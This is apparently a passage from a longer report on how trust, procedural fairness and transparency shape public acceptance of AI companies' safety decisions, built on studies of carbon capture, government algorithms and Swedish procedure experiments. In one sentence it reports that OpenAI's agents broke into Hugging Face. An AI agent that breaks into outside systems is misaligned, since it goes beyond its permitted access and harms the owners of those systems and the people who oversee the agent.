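Carbon capture and storage takes carbon dioxide from power plants and other large industrial sites and stores it underground. As with AI safety, most people cannot check experts' claims about it and have to rely on their trust in the organisations that make them. In *Competence-Based and Integrity-Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance of Carbon Dioxide Capture*, Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009) tested how trust in such an organisation affects acceptance of the technology.

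They ran two experiments at Leiden University, with 73 students in one and 75 in the other. The students read about an unnamed "Organization A" that either supported or opposed carbon capture. In the competence experiment, the researchers described the organisation as having either a lot of knowledge and experience or very little. In the integrity experiment, they described it either as honest, open about its activities and willing to answer critical questions, or as the reverse. Trust based on integrity in this sense is fairly close to procedural trust. The table gives Terwel's figures for the students' average acceptance of carbon capture, on a scale from 1 to 7.

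| Description of the organisation | Acceptance when it supported the technology | Acceptance when it opposed the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 4.71 | 3.28 |
| Not competent | 4.25 | 4.60 |
| Honest and open | 4.78 | 4.11 |
| Dishonest and closed | 3.59 | 4.72 |

Students followed an organisation's position on the technology if the organisation was competent, but disregarded it if not. They accepted the technology less when a dishonest organisation favoured it. An honest organisation's position had no statistically significant effect, although average acceptance shifted towards it.

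Terwel attributes this pattern to a known asymmetry in how people judge one another. Good news about competence counts for more than bad news, probably because experts sometimes perform badly but novices rarely perform brilliantly. For integrity, bad news counts for more, since even dishonest people tell the truth much of the time, while a single serious lie suggests that someone is dishonest.

The two kinds of trust also seemed to involve different reasoning. Students saw larger benefits in carbon capture when a competent organisation supported it, and this accounted for their greater acceptance. Terwel did not find that perceived benefits explained the effect of integrity in the same way. In an explanation he proposed only after seeing the data, he suggests that students rejected a dishonest organisation's position at once, perhaps emotionally, and then lowered their estimate of the benefits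 to justify the rejection.

If the result holds for AI, a developer with a reputation for dishonesty could reduce trust in a sound safeguard just by supporting it. Users might take its claim that a model is too dangerous to release as advertising, or as an excuse for keeping the model from competitors. This extrapolates from small groups of students who read about a fictional organisation, whereas people who use an AI company's products every day have their own experience of the company.

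People can distrust an organization they consider competent if they doubt its motives. In a survey of the general public, Terwel found that people trusted environmental groups more than industrial companies on carbon capture, although they rated the two as equally competent. The gap arose because respondents thought the environmental groups were acting for the public and the companies for themselves.

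A company that tries to gain trust by stressing its concern for the public can lose trust instead. In a follow-up experiment, people trusted an industrial company less when it gave an environmental argument for carbon capture than when it gave an economic one, because the environmental argument seemed dishonest. This difference disappeared when the company gave both arguments. An AI company might therefore gain more trust by admitting that a restriction also protects it from lawsuits and bad publicity than by presenting the restriction purely as a public service.

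The right response to a failure also depends on which kind of trust it has damaged. Terwel cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a lapse of competence, and a denial worked better after an alleged lapse of integrity. An apology admits fault, and people readily forgive a mistake but treat an admitted deception as a sign of bad character. The finding is poor guidance for a company that has actually deceived the public, because a denial will damage trust further if the evidence comes out.

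### Why a safety record is hard to read

Performance-based trust needs a record that people can see. The students in London got one because the experimenters showed them the true risk 16 times in a row. AI safety decisions rarely come with such feedback. If a company withholds a model that would have helped someone build a weapon, and no attack happens, the public can't tell whether the decision prevented one. Users can see that a model refused their request, but not whether the refusal prevented any harm.

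A clean record can be weak evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose that a developer's systems have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each year if its safeguard is worthless, and a 2.5 percent chance if the safeguard works. Ten years would pass without a disaster about 60 percent of the time with the worthless safeguard and 78 percent with the working one. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance that the safeguard works at only about 56 percent. Real developers do not have ten years with the same system. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and a record built on one model may not carry over to the next.

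Safety failures are much easier to see than successes. The public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it has no list of the break-ins that the company's controls prevented. In Terwel's results, good news persuades people most when it is about competence, but safety work produces little good news that outsiders can verify.

There is some evidence of how well safety decisions work. A developer can measure how often a safeguard blocks simulated attacks, and some harms, such as minor fraud, are common enough to count. Outsiders can learn a good deal from such figures, provided they trust the people who ran the tests and chose the pass mark. Performance-based trust in a safety decision therefore depends partly on trust in their honesty.

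People may also fall back on values when they cannot judge performance. In their study of electromagnetic fields, Siegrist and colleagues found only a weak link between past performance and confidence, but a direct link from trust in motives to confidence. According to Twyman and colleagues, the researchers suspected that respondents knew too little about the risk to judge anyone's record and relied on motives instead. Earle and Siegrist tested this in 2006 by comparing a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one. Performance did affect confidence more strongly for the familiar risk, but the rest of the earlier pattern did not reappear. It is plausible that people use fairness in a similar way when they judge AI safety decisions, but there is little direct evidence for this.

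### What people give up for a better algorithm

Research on government algorithms gives reason to doubt that honesty and openness matter a great deal, although the evidence so far suggests they should. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 people from samples designed to represent the German population.

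The first experiment, with about 600 participants, concerned software that predicts where burglaries will happen so that the police can patrol there. Participants made ten choices, each time between two versions of the software and a third option of using none. The versions differed in four ways:

- Effectiveness was the share of actual burglaries that the software had predicted: 5, 10 or 15 percent.
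- Transparency had three levels. Either only the software company knew how the system worked, or the police understood its general logic, or independent experts tested it thoroughly.
- Stakeholders had no involvement, gave their opinions, or had to consent to the system's use.
- The cost to each household was 6, 12 or 18 euros a year.

The researchers used participants' choices to estimate each feature's utility, or how much it added to an option's appeal. Each extra percentage point of effectiveness added about 0.15. Making the system transparent enough for the police to understand added about 0.68, as much as 4.5 points of effectiveness. Raising effectiveness from 5 to 10 percent added about 0.75, enough to outweigh a lack of transparency. Participants preferred a system that predicted 10 percent of burglaries and cost 6 euros to having no system, even if it was completely opaque and involved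 no stakeholders.

The second experiment had 2,661 participants and added software that predicts skin cancer. Some participants chose among systems that caught 5 to 15 percent of cases, and others among systems that caught 85 to 95 percent. Participants valued transparency as much as roughly 4 percentage points of effectiveness in the low range and more than 6 in the high range. Results for policing and medicine were similar.

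Participants valued independent testing no more than a general understanding of the system by the organisation using it, and they valued requiring stakeholders' consent no more than asking for their opinions. By contrast, 86 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they wanted AI developers to meet independent safety standards. People can sincerely favour independent scrutiny and still give it little weight when it competes with another feature.

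König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency for small gains in effectiveness, but these gains may not be small. An increase from 5 to 10 percent doubles the number of burglaries the police can anticipate, and an increase from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of cancers the software misses. The low range ran only from 5 to 15 percent, so participants valued transparency at nearly half of the full range of effectiveness they were offered.

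The design also removed one of the main reasons for wanting transparency, because participants read each effectiveness figure as a fact supplied by the researchers and had no need to ask whether it was true. An AI company that says its safeguard stops 95 percent of attacks has an interest in being believed, so its claim needs independent testing to be credible. People who would accept an opaque system known to work might not accept one when only its maker says it works.

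König and colleagues add that their participants had not suffered from the algorithms and saw them mainly as useful tools. They expect transparency to matter more to people whom a system has harmed. They also cite Starke and Lünich, who found that people cared little about the performance of algorithms used at the highest levels of political decision-making and wanted strong accountability or no algorithm at all. Deciding who gets access to a powerful cyber tool may be closer to those decisions than to burglary prediction.

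### Trust in the organisation behind the algorithm

Another analysis, *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022), seems to point the other way. It examined support for using the same two kinds of software at all. It reports the same number of participants, polling firm and performance levels as the second conjoint experiment, so the two papers appear to draw on a single survey and do not count as independent evidence.

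Participants saw examples of systems that caught either around 10 percent or around 90 percent of cases. They then answered general questions about whether the police or doctors should use such software, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 0 to 1. The higher detection rate raised average support only from 0.60 to 0.63 for policing and from 0.64 to 0.66 for skin cancer detection.

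Trust in institutions had a stronger association with support. The researchers measured trust in parliament, the courts, the police and the public administration for the policing case, and trust in the health ministry, the health system, doctors and hospitals for the skin cancer case. With other characteristics held constant, people with complete trust scored higher on support than people with no trust, by 0.11 to 0.12 for policing and 0.15 to 0.17 for skin cancer. How much people valued security or health mattered slightly more, and a general fear of technology mattered most.

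Comparing people who have complete trust with people who have none somewhat overstates the effect of trust, because few people are at either extreme. A more typical difference is one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average person and someone noticeably more trusting. That difference was associated with a change of about 0.03 in support, much the same as the effect of the performance treatment. It is still striking that raising detection from about one case in ten to nine in ten changed support no more than an ordinary difference in trust does.

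A second weakness of the comparison is that Wenzelburger and colleagues assigned performance at random but only measured trust. Performance therefore caused the difference in support, but something else, such as a generally favourable view of the state, may explain both trust and support. The researchers also did not ask why people trusted the institutions. Someone may trust the police because officers treat people fairly or because they catch burglars, so the result does not show that procedural trust outweighs performance-based trust.

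The two analyses therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. König and colleagues asked which of two systems people would choose, and anyone can see which is better when 5 percent and 10 percent appear side by side. Wenzelburger and colleagues asked whether people supported such software in general, after each person had seen only strong or only weak examples. Most people don't know what a good detection rate is, so they could judge little from the number alone. The conjoint data fit this explanation, since people who saw only weak systems were no more likely to reject all of them than people who saw only strong ones.

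The public usually has nothing to compare an AI safety decision with. When a company announces that a model has met its standard, hardly anyone knows what score a safer or more dangerous model would have had, so people's existing trust in the company probably matters more than the score. The conjoint results are more relevant to direct choices, such as when a customer compares two chatbots or a government buys one of several monitoring systems. In those cases, a developer could win customers with better performance even if it disclosed less than its rivals.

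### Better performance and less control

Good performance can also raise trust while making people feel less in control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, report a vignette experiment with 1,201 people in the United Kingdom and analyse responses from 1,198 of them. Each participant read three descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and risk assessment for bail.

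Participants read descriptions of government work. In some, human officials did the work. In others, AI did routine parts of it, and the description explained the benefits. The rest gave the same benefits and added one of three problems: the government would come to depend on AI and lose human expertise, people could not fully contest its decisions, or nobody could properly see how it reached them. After each description, participants rated their trust in the government and their sense that the public was losing control over important decisions.

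When participants read only about the benefits, average trust in the government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Their sense of lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants read about the same benefits and one of the three problems, their sense of lost control rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

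Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI because it works, people are pleased with the results, and wider use then draws attention to how hard the system is to question or remove. This remains a prediction, because their experiment described the whole sequence in a few paragraphs of text and did not track anyone's opinion over time.

The wording may also explain part of the large drop in trust. Participants read criticisms of AI but no matching criticisms of human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge. A single trust score covered both whether the government acts in citizens' best interests and whether it makes quick and good decisions, so the results cannot show whether participants lost trust in its motives, its competence or both.

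König and colleagues also told their participants that an opaque algorithm might hide biases, and most still chose effectiveness over transparency. The studies' results probably differ because they asked people to do different things. A person can prefer the more effective of two opaque systems and still resent living under a government that uses them. A company can predict sales from people's choices between products, but their resentment is a better guide to whether they will accept its authority.

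The British result applies more closely to some AI safety decisions than to others. Shelving an unreleased model takes nothing away from most people and is unlikely to make them feel they have lost control. Suspending someone's account because of an automated warning is much closer to what the experiment described, especially if the user cannot find out why or appeal. Wuttke and colleagues did not include an AI system with a working right of appeal, so it is unknown whether adding one would restore the trust people lost when they learned there was none.

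## How much fair procedure adds to acceptance

If people resent decisions they cannot question, a fairer process should make them more willing to accept decisions that go against them. Psychologists call this procedural fairness theory, and it has shaped advice to courts, police forces and governments for decades. Most of the evidence for it is about how fair people think a process was. When researchers changed the process itself, they usually found much smaller effects on acceptance.

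### Why losers might care about fairness

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged mock trials with students. In some trials, each side's lawyer decided what evidence to present, as in American courts. In others, a court investigator gathered the evidence for both sides. Students generally found the trials with their own lawyers fairer and were more satisfied with the verdict, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will let someone else decide a dispute if they can control how their case is presented, because they expect this control to lead to a fairer result.

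E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler thought this explanation was incomplete. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), they argued that people also treat a process as a sign of their standing in a group and of whether those in charge respect them. By their reasoning, a person may value a hearing that cannot change the decision. If a company suspends a user's account without explanation, the user may feel accused as well as inconvenienced. A release threshold applies to everyone alike, so it involves much less of this personal treatment.

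In 1998, Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind added an explanation based on uncertainty. People depend on authorities that could exploit them, and often cannot tell whether those authorities deserve trust, so they rely on the fairness of the procedure, which is easier to observe. Van Dijke and Verboon's *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects* (2010) summarises evidence that voice, the chance to state one's view before a decision, raises perceived fairness most when people are unsure whether an authority is trustworthy. It has less effect when they have already made up their minds. If so, a fair process would do little to win over the many Americans who already have no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A new regulator with no reputation would gain more from one.

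Most of the research on this theory concerns decisions about one person, such as a court ruling or a refused building permit. AI companies make such decisions when they ban a user or reject an application for restricted access. A release threshold or a training pause affects many people at once, as a tax rise does, so these findings apply to it less directly.

### The Swedish experiments

The most serious challenge to the theory is *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016), which argues that democratic governments can do little to make a policy more accepted by improving how they decide on it.

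A 2009 survey of 500 journal articles found only 52 that reported experiments that changed the procedure, and only three of those measured acceptance of the decision. The rest compared people who thought a process was fair with people who thought it was unfair. People tend to call a process fair when they like its result, so part of the apparent effect of fairness in these comparisons comes from getting the result they wanted.

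Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In 18 vignette experiments, participants considered a proposal, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and gave their own preference. They then read what the decision was and who had made it. In the other nine, which were field experiments, the researchers gave each school class an average of about $290 to spend on a celebration or donate to Doctors Without Borders. After about 20 minutes of discussion, the class reached a decision through a randomly assigned procedure. In all 27 experiments, participants rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

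The researchers analysed the results with a model that has five causal paths:

- A runs from the procedure to perceived fairness.
- B runs from perceived fairness to acceptance.
- C runs from outcome favourability to perceived fairness.
- D runs from outcome favourability directly to acceptance.
- E runs from the procedure directly to acceptance. Procedural fairness theory does not predict this path, but the researchers included it to check whether procedure worked in some other way.

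The total effects on acceptance are therefore:

- procedure: A×B + E
- outcome favourability: D + C×B

Changing a procedure may have little effect on acceptance, even if perceived fairness and acceptance are strongly linked, because the change may barely alter perceived fairness.

The table gives the estimates from two of their studies. In the first, the researchers recruited 312 adults at Gothenburg's central station, who read that either a referendum or expert administrators had decided on the religious symbols ban. In the second, a survey experiment, 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel read that either a referendum or the local council had decided whether to ban begging. All variables run from 0 to 1.

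| Path or total | Station travellers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| A: procedure to perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.123 |
| B: perceived fairness to acceptance | 0.378 | 0.467 |
| C: outcome favourability to perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.258 |
| D: outcome favourability to acceptance | 0.323 | 0.295 |
| E: procedure to acceptance | −0.011 | −0.034 |
| Total effect of procedure | 0.097 | 0.024 |
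| Total effect of outcome favourability | 0.397 | 0.416 |

Among the travellers, the total effect on acceptance was 0.097 for procedure (0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011) and 0.397 for outcome favourability (0.323 + 0.196 × 0.378). On the original seven-point scale, a referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points compared with a decision by experts, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 2.4. In the national panel, people thought the referendum was fairer than a council decision, but its total effect on acceptance was too small to distinguish from zero.

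Across the 27 main experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, the outcome effects average about 0.33 and the procedural effects about 0.04. They describe the outcome effect as about twice the procedural effect, but only a few experiments come close to that ratio. The outcome effect was statistically significant in all 27 experiments, and the procedural effect in seven.

In 25 of the 27, people also judged the same procedure to be fairer when they got the outcome they wanted.

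One field experiment tested a situation fairly close to that of an AI company that consults the public before its own specialists decide. Experts chose how to use a sum of money, and only some classes could discuss the proposal beforehand. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. Obvious unfairness had a larger effect. In another field experiment, the researchers favoured whichever option had lost the first vote and forced some classes to vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 lower in those classes than in classes whose vote the researchers respected.

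The field experiments also suggest that people who only imagine losing overstate how much they would mind. The average outcome effect was about 0.21 with real money and 0.39 in the vignettes. Two vignette experiments that described the same choice between a celebration and charity found outcome effects above 0.5. The classroom discussion may have softened the disappointment in the field experiments. Procedure also had smaller effects in the field experiments, so their results do not support the theory either.

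Most of the experiments compared procedures that were all reasonably democratic, in a country with well-established public institutions. Someone on the losing side may see little difference between a referendum and a council vote. None of the experiments compared an open public process with a private company deciding in secret, a difference that might have a larger effect on acceptance.

### What a fair process can still change

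*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) provides further evidence that outcomes matter, from two survey experiments with the general population. Arnesen varied both whether people could influence a decision and whether it went their way. People found a decision much more acceptable when they liked the outcome, but having influence generally made no difference. He takes this as support for "stealth democracy", the view that citizens prefer to be involved in politics as little as possible. The result does not establish that view, because people may want a say even if having one does not make them more willing to accept a decision they dislike.

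In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Werner and Marien (2022) compare public participation with the usual alternative, in which elected representatives decide. In 12 Dutch and Swedish experiments with 5,352 participants, people rated participatory processes as fairer in every case, even when they disliked the outcome. Werner and Marien question the standard that researchers use, which is whether losers end up as content as winners, because participation will always look disappointing by that test.

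Three of the experiments were new. Dutch participants watched a cartoon in which either the mayor and councillors or a forum of 40 residents drawn by lot made a local decision. When the choice was between hiring police officers and hiring social workers to help schoolchildren, the forum raised perceived fairness by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while getting the preferred plan raised it by only 0.04. When the decision was whether to open a reception centre for Syrian refugees, the forum raised perceived fairness by 0.09, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.13.

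The other nine experiments used data from Esaiasson and colleagues, who had focused on acceptance, whereas Werner and Marien measured perceived fairness. The two teams' results are therefore compatible. In the study on begging, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.20 among people who disliked the decision and by 0.06 among those who liked it, according to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*. Yet it hardly changed acceptance in the sample as a whole. An AI company that let the public take part in a decision might similarly persuade opponents that the process was fairer without making them much more willing to accept the decision.

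A procedure that people see as fairer could still help the company later. Esaiasson and colleagues limit their conclusion to whether people accept specific decisions, and they suggest that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the long term.

Magalhães and Abril provide some evidence for this in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*. They adapted the Swedish design to measure support for an authority and tested it online with 939 people in Portugal in 2017. Participants imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring run-down historic buildings and making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, but the process varied. For example, some participants read that the mayor had let citizens speak at a public meeting, while others read that the mayor had decided at a closed meeting. In other versions,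 the mayor had consulted either independent experts or only local politicians from the mayor's party.

A fair process raised satisfaction with the mayor's office about twice as much as a favourable outcome did. The standardised effects were 0.42 and 0.20 for the public meeting, and 0.37 and 0.19 for independent advice. The effect of procedure may have been this large partly because both projects were worthwhile, so nobody lost much, and because the unfair versions were plainly unfair. The participants were also volunteers recruited through social networks and similar channels. They answered straight after reading the story, so the experiment measured first impressions of an authority and cannot show whether trust lasts.

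Losers may also need to believe that they will sometimes win. *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* describes how democratic procedures reassure losers by offering them a fair chance next time, and raises the question of what happens if they never win. Users of an AI system have no future election to win. A security researcher who is refused access to one model after another could reasonably conclude that the process will never work in her favour, even if the company handles her applications politely.

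### Moral conviction and existing distrust

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argue that people who see an outcome as a matter of right and wrong care little about whether the procedure was fair. In the terms of the Swedish model, the direct effect of the outcome (D) is so strong for them that perceived fairness (B) hardly matters.

One of their studies concerned Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy whom US agents seized from his relatives in Miami in 2000 to return him to his father. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after the raid. People's moral convictions about where the boy belonged predicted their reactions better than their earlier views of how fair the authorities were did. Jaime Napier and Tyler challenged this theory in 2008, arguing that people with strong convictions still care about procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues also cite survey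 experiments by Earle and Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue mattered to them.

Someone who thinks it is wrong to build ever more powerful AI is unlikely to accept a launch just because the company held a consultation first. Someone who sees open access to technology as a basic freedom may also reject a restriction, however careful the process behind it. People probably have weaker opinions on whether a coding tool should come out in October or November, so a fair procedure can do more to make them accept the decision.

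Existing trust also changes how people respond to a process. In three studies, Bianchi, Brockner, Van den Bos and colleagues (2015) found that people who trusted an authority reacted especially badly to a poor outcome from an unfair process, while people who distrusted it reacted especially well to a good outcome from a fair process. A distrusted AI company may therefore get more credit for fairness when people like the result than when it needs them to accept a loss.

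A fair process can make a loss harder to accept. People who receive a bad result often look for an explanation, and an unfair process gives them something other than themselves to blame. *Sometimes Unfair Procedures Have Nice Aspects* (Van den Bos et al., 1999) reports three experiments that support this account. People in them sometimes reacted more negatively after a fair procedure than after an unfair one. This is most relevant to judgements of individuals. If a company refuses an applicant access to a cyber tool after a thorough review, the applicant cannot easily blame the refusal on a careless process.

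The company's power over the applicant also matters. *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects* (van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer, 2010) reports that unfair procedures reduce trust particularly when an authority has a lot of power over the people it deals with. A company has that kind of power over an organisation that applies for the only tool of its kind.

### Process and outcome in company algorithms

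Research on commercial algorithms is closer to AI safety decisions in one respect, because private companies make the decisions. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys with more than 4,200 responses from Americans on a paid online platform. Participants read up to 30 short descriptions of algorithmic decisions about advertisements, music recommendations, video removal, hiring or insurance claims. They rated how much they agreed that each decision was legitimate, on a hidden scale from −100 to +100.

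One survey used stories about a decision made by an algorithm, varying both the outcome for the person affected and the safeguards around the algorithm. A bad outcome lowered perceived legitimacy by 27 points. Compared with only telling people that a computer program had made the decision, a right of appeal raised perceived legitimacy by 8 points and an annual outside audit raised it by 3. Human oversight made no clear difference, and an impact assessment lowered it by nearly 5 points. The right of appeal thus offset a little under a third of the drop from a bad outcome.

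The reasons behind a decision mattered more than any of these safeguards. Perceived legitimacy fell by 40 to 47 points when an algorithm relied partly on race, and by 23 to 35 points when it relied on the day of the week. In the surveys that included both these factors and the safeguards, a right of appeal had no clear effect. An appeals process therefore probably won't restore the legitimacy a company loses by refusing people access on irrelevant grounds.

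These results apply best to decisions about individual users, such as suspending an account or rejecting an application, and less well to decisions about release thresholds and training pauses. Another limitation is that participants were judging what happened to somebody else.

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, a companion study of public policy, mistakes by human decision-makers reduced perceived legitimacy more than the same mistakes by algorithms. An AI company that replaces automated refusals with human review might therefore face harsher reactions to the errors that remain.

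### Safety decisions that most people already favour

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, so many of them will welcome a decision to pause training or shelve a model. The Swedish results suggest that they would accept such a decision almost regardless of how the company made it. They would probably also call the process fairer because they liked the result.

People who want caution could see the same process as much less fair if it led to a release. In the Swedish national panel, outcome favourability changed perceived fairness by 0.258, about twice as much as the choice between a referendum and a council decision did. A company that shelves one model and releases the next could therefore lose these people's goodwill even if it follows the same procedure both times.

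Better procedure is still worthwhile for popular decisions. It may improve the decisions, and it may earn trust that the company needs when it later has to do something unpopular, although there is little evidence for this second benefit.

### Safety decisions that impose visible losses

When OpenAI limited Astra's cyber tools and withdrew GPT-4o, some users lost something they valued. In such cases, reducing the loss will probably do more for acceptance than improving the process. A company could narrow a restriction, give verified defenders access, or keep an old model available longer. In the Swedish model, a more favourable outcome increases acceptance directly and also makes the process seem fairer.

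Some losses are unavoidable because defenders may need the same function that attackers want. A company then has to rely more on procedure, and the experiments suggest that it should start by avoiding obvious unfairness, such as overturning the result of a consultation it had promised to respect or judging applicants on irrelevant grounds. It should also let individuals appeal decisions about them. Even a small gain in acceptance could be useful when a restriction affects millions of users.

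Procedure matters relatively more when the public is closely divided, because any decision will disappoint about as many people as it pleases. Suppose 55 percent of people want a company to release a model and 45 percent want it withheld. On the estimates for the Gothenburg travellers, siding with the majority instead of the minority would raise average acceptance by only a tenth of 0.397, or about 0.04. Deciding by referendum instead of leaving the choice to experts would raise it by 0.097. The outcome would matter more than the procedure only if at least 62 percent of people were on the same side. AI companies do not hold referendums, and most of the other changes in procedure in the Swedish experiments had smaller effects. With the averages from all 27 experiments, the threshold falls to about 57 percent.

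## Transparency: what disclosure does to trust and acceptance

A company can explain a safety decision without giving up any control over it, which makes transparency one of the easiest procedural reforms to adopt. Its supporters expect people to notice and understand what the company publishes, check it or believe someone who has, and then judge the decision on better information. Any of these steps can fail. People may not read the document, or may have no way to check it. Disclosure can also work as intended and still lower acceptance, because the document may show that the decision was a bad one.

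### Four things a company can disclose

Much depends on what the company discloses:

- The decision itself: the company announces that it has released, restricted, paused, changed or withdrawn a system.
- The reasons: it explains why, and who is responsible.
- The process and evidence: it shows who took part, which options they considered and what the tests found.
- The workings of the system: it shows how the model or safeguard operates, which in the fullest case means publishing the code and training data.

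OpenAI's account of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra covered the decision and the reasons but gave little of the evidence.

When a decision is announced without an explanation, people can object to it but have almost no basis for judging it. In the British comedy series *Little Britain*, an official types in a claimant's details and says only "Computer says no". Similarly, a chatbot user who gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether a rule or a fault caused it. Still, people cannot judge a decision they have never heard of, and if users discover a restriction for themselves, they may think the company wanted to hide it.

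### The case for giving reasons

People seem more willing to accept a decision-making process when they learn the reasoning behind the decision. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) found this in vignette experiments about representatives who make decisions in schools. The representatives could decide in private, as long as they explained themselves carefully afterwards. Full openness increased acceptance further only when the debate came close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument. However, these experiments measured acceptance of the process, and the Swedish experiments on fair procedure showed that people can think better of a process without accepting the decision much more.

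There is also a theoretical argument for giving the public the reasons for a decision instead of a full record of the process, at least if the aim is perceived legitimacy. People who deliberate in front of an audience find it harder to change their minds, disagree with colleagues or ask questions that might sound stupid. A team working out whether a strange test result is dangerous needs to ask many such questions. Full records are too long for most people to use. Publishing them may only make people suspect that the company is still hiding the "real" meeting or the "real" code. The records may also disappoint people, since most organisations make decisions in a fairly disorganised way. A page of reasons is short enough to read, and decision-makers who know they will have to write one have a motive to think the matter through first.

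The obvious weakness is that a company can act for one reason and publish another. It could, for example, present a launch delayed by a lack of computing power as a decision made out of caution. Defenders of the argument reply that powerful people behave less differently in private than many people suspect, citing Naurin's (2007) finding that lobbyists in the European Union have to present serious arguments behind closed doors too. This is thin support for trusting an AI company's stated reasons, because a lobbyist has to persuade an official who can say no, whereas managers who approve a launch may only have to persuade each other. Someone therefore needs to compare the published reasons with the record, and auditors and researchers could do so because the process would be open to them.

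### Openness and the appearance of openness

Even if a company opened up its process, most people would judge it from second-hand accounts. *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht, 2013) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants that separated actual transparency from cues about transparency, such as a statement from an outside source. Participants who thought political decision-makers had been transparent also thought the process was fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression of transparency came largely from the cues, and actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance.

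Perceived transparency correlates with acceptance, but this may be partly because people who like a decision rate the process behind it as more open. The weak effect of actual transparency is a bigger problem for reformers. If it carries over to AI companies, a company could get less credit for publishing a long, honest technical document than it would from a favorable headline, and it could get no credit for extensive disclosure if commentators call it secretive.

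People's existing attitudes also differ. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, note that transparency raised trust in some experiments and lowered it in others. They criticise this research for not separating citizens by their existing attitudes and political awareness. If OpenAI admitted an error, people who already distrust the company might take it as confirmation and people who trust it might take it as a sign of honesty, so an average over both groups would show little effect.

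The effect of transparency may also depend on the subject of the decision. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that transparency is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs over life, death or well-being. Many AI safety decisions involve such trade-offs. A release threshold, for example, implies that some chance of serious harm is worth accepting for a useful product, and a company that says so explicitly may offend people who would otherwise have accepted the threshold.

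### Why a good process does not show that a system is safe

A more basic objection to disclosing the process is that people can know how developers built a system without knowing how it behaves. Developers of machine-learning systems cannot reliably predict a system's behavior from the steps they took to build it.

In April 2024, for example, Amsterdam's public register of algorithms had an entry on a system that estimates the risk that someone is letting a home illegally to tourists. According to the entry, the developers had studied how to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. They had also used a standard method to show staff which features drove each risk score, planned research into bias, and prepared training to stop staff from relying on the system too much. The entry gave no evidence that any of these precautions worked and no figure for the system's accuracy,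 so readers could not tell from it whether the system was right 60 percent or 99 percent of the time.

An AI developer can truthfully report that it consulted experts, paid people to attack its model, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, yet the model may still be easy to misuse. A more useful disclosure would list the harms the developer meant to prevent, how it measured each one, the results it required, the results it got, and what it gave up where its aims conflicted.

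Information about the process is still useful. If outsiders learn that a developer never tested for a particular danger, they know that clean results are little evidence about it. And people who care whether a decision-maker listened to them or considered their interests cannot find that out from a test score.

### Explaining the system

Access to the system itself directly helps very few people. Most users could do nothing with a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and specialists cannot tell whether a model is safe just by reading the weights.

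In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen distinguished between whether outsiders can inspect an algorithm (accessibility) and whether the people it affects can learn why it produced a result (explainability). He tested both in two vignette experiments, one about a refused visa application and one about suspected welfare fraud. Explainability increased trust more than accessibility did, and some of the benefit extended to the human official who used the algorithm. The effects differed between the two cases, so an explanation that works for one kind of decision may not work for another.

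The explanation probably has to cover the particular decision. Lee and colleagues (2019) explained to people step by step how an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Many understood the explanation, but it did not make them think the algorithm was fairer. Perceived fairness rose when the groups could discuss the result, try alternatives and depart from the algorithm's recommendation, even though 80 percent of the groups kept the algorithm's division. People may have valued having a say, or found that they could not improve on the algorithm.

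*AI in the Public Eye* describes an experiment with 932 Finnish civil servants in which disclosure had a clearer benefit. Disclosing the algorithm made automated child welfare assessments seem considerably more legitimate to them, as did involving a human in the decision. Civil servants probably know more about such systems than the families whose cases they handle, so the result may not hold for the public.

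All these experiments concern decisions about individuals or small groups, so they apply better to refused requests and suspended accounts than to training pauses.

### Disclosing bad news

Sometimes disclosure gives people a good reason to say no. Petersen and colleagues (2021) studied this in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a COVID-19 vaccine, while others read specific information that was either favourable or unfavourable.

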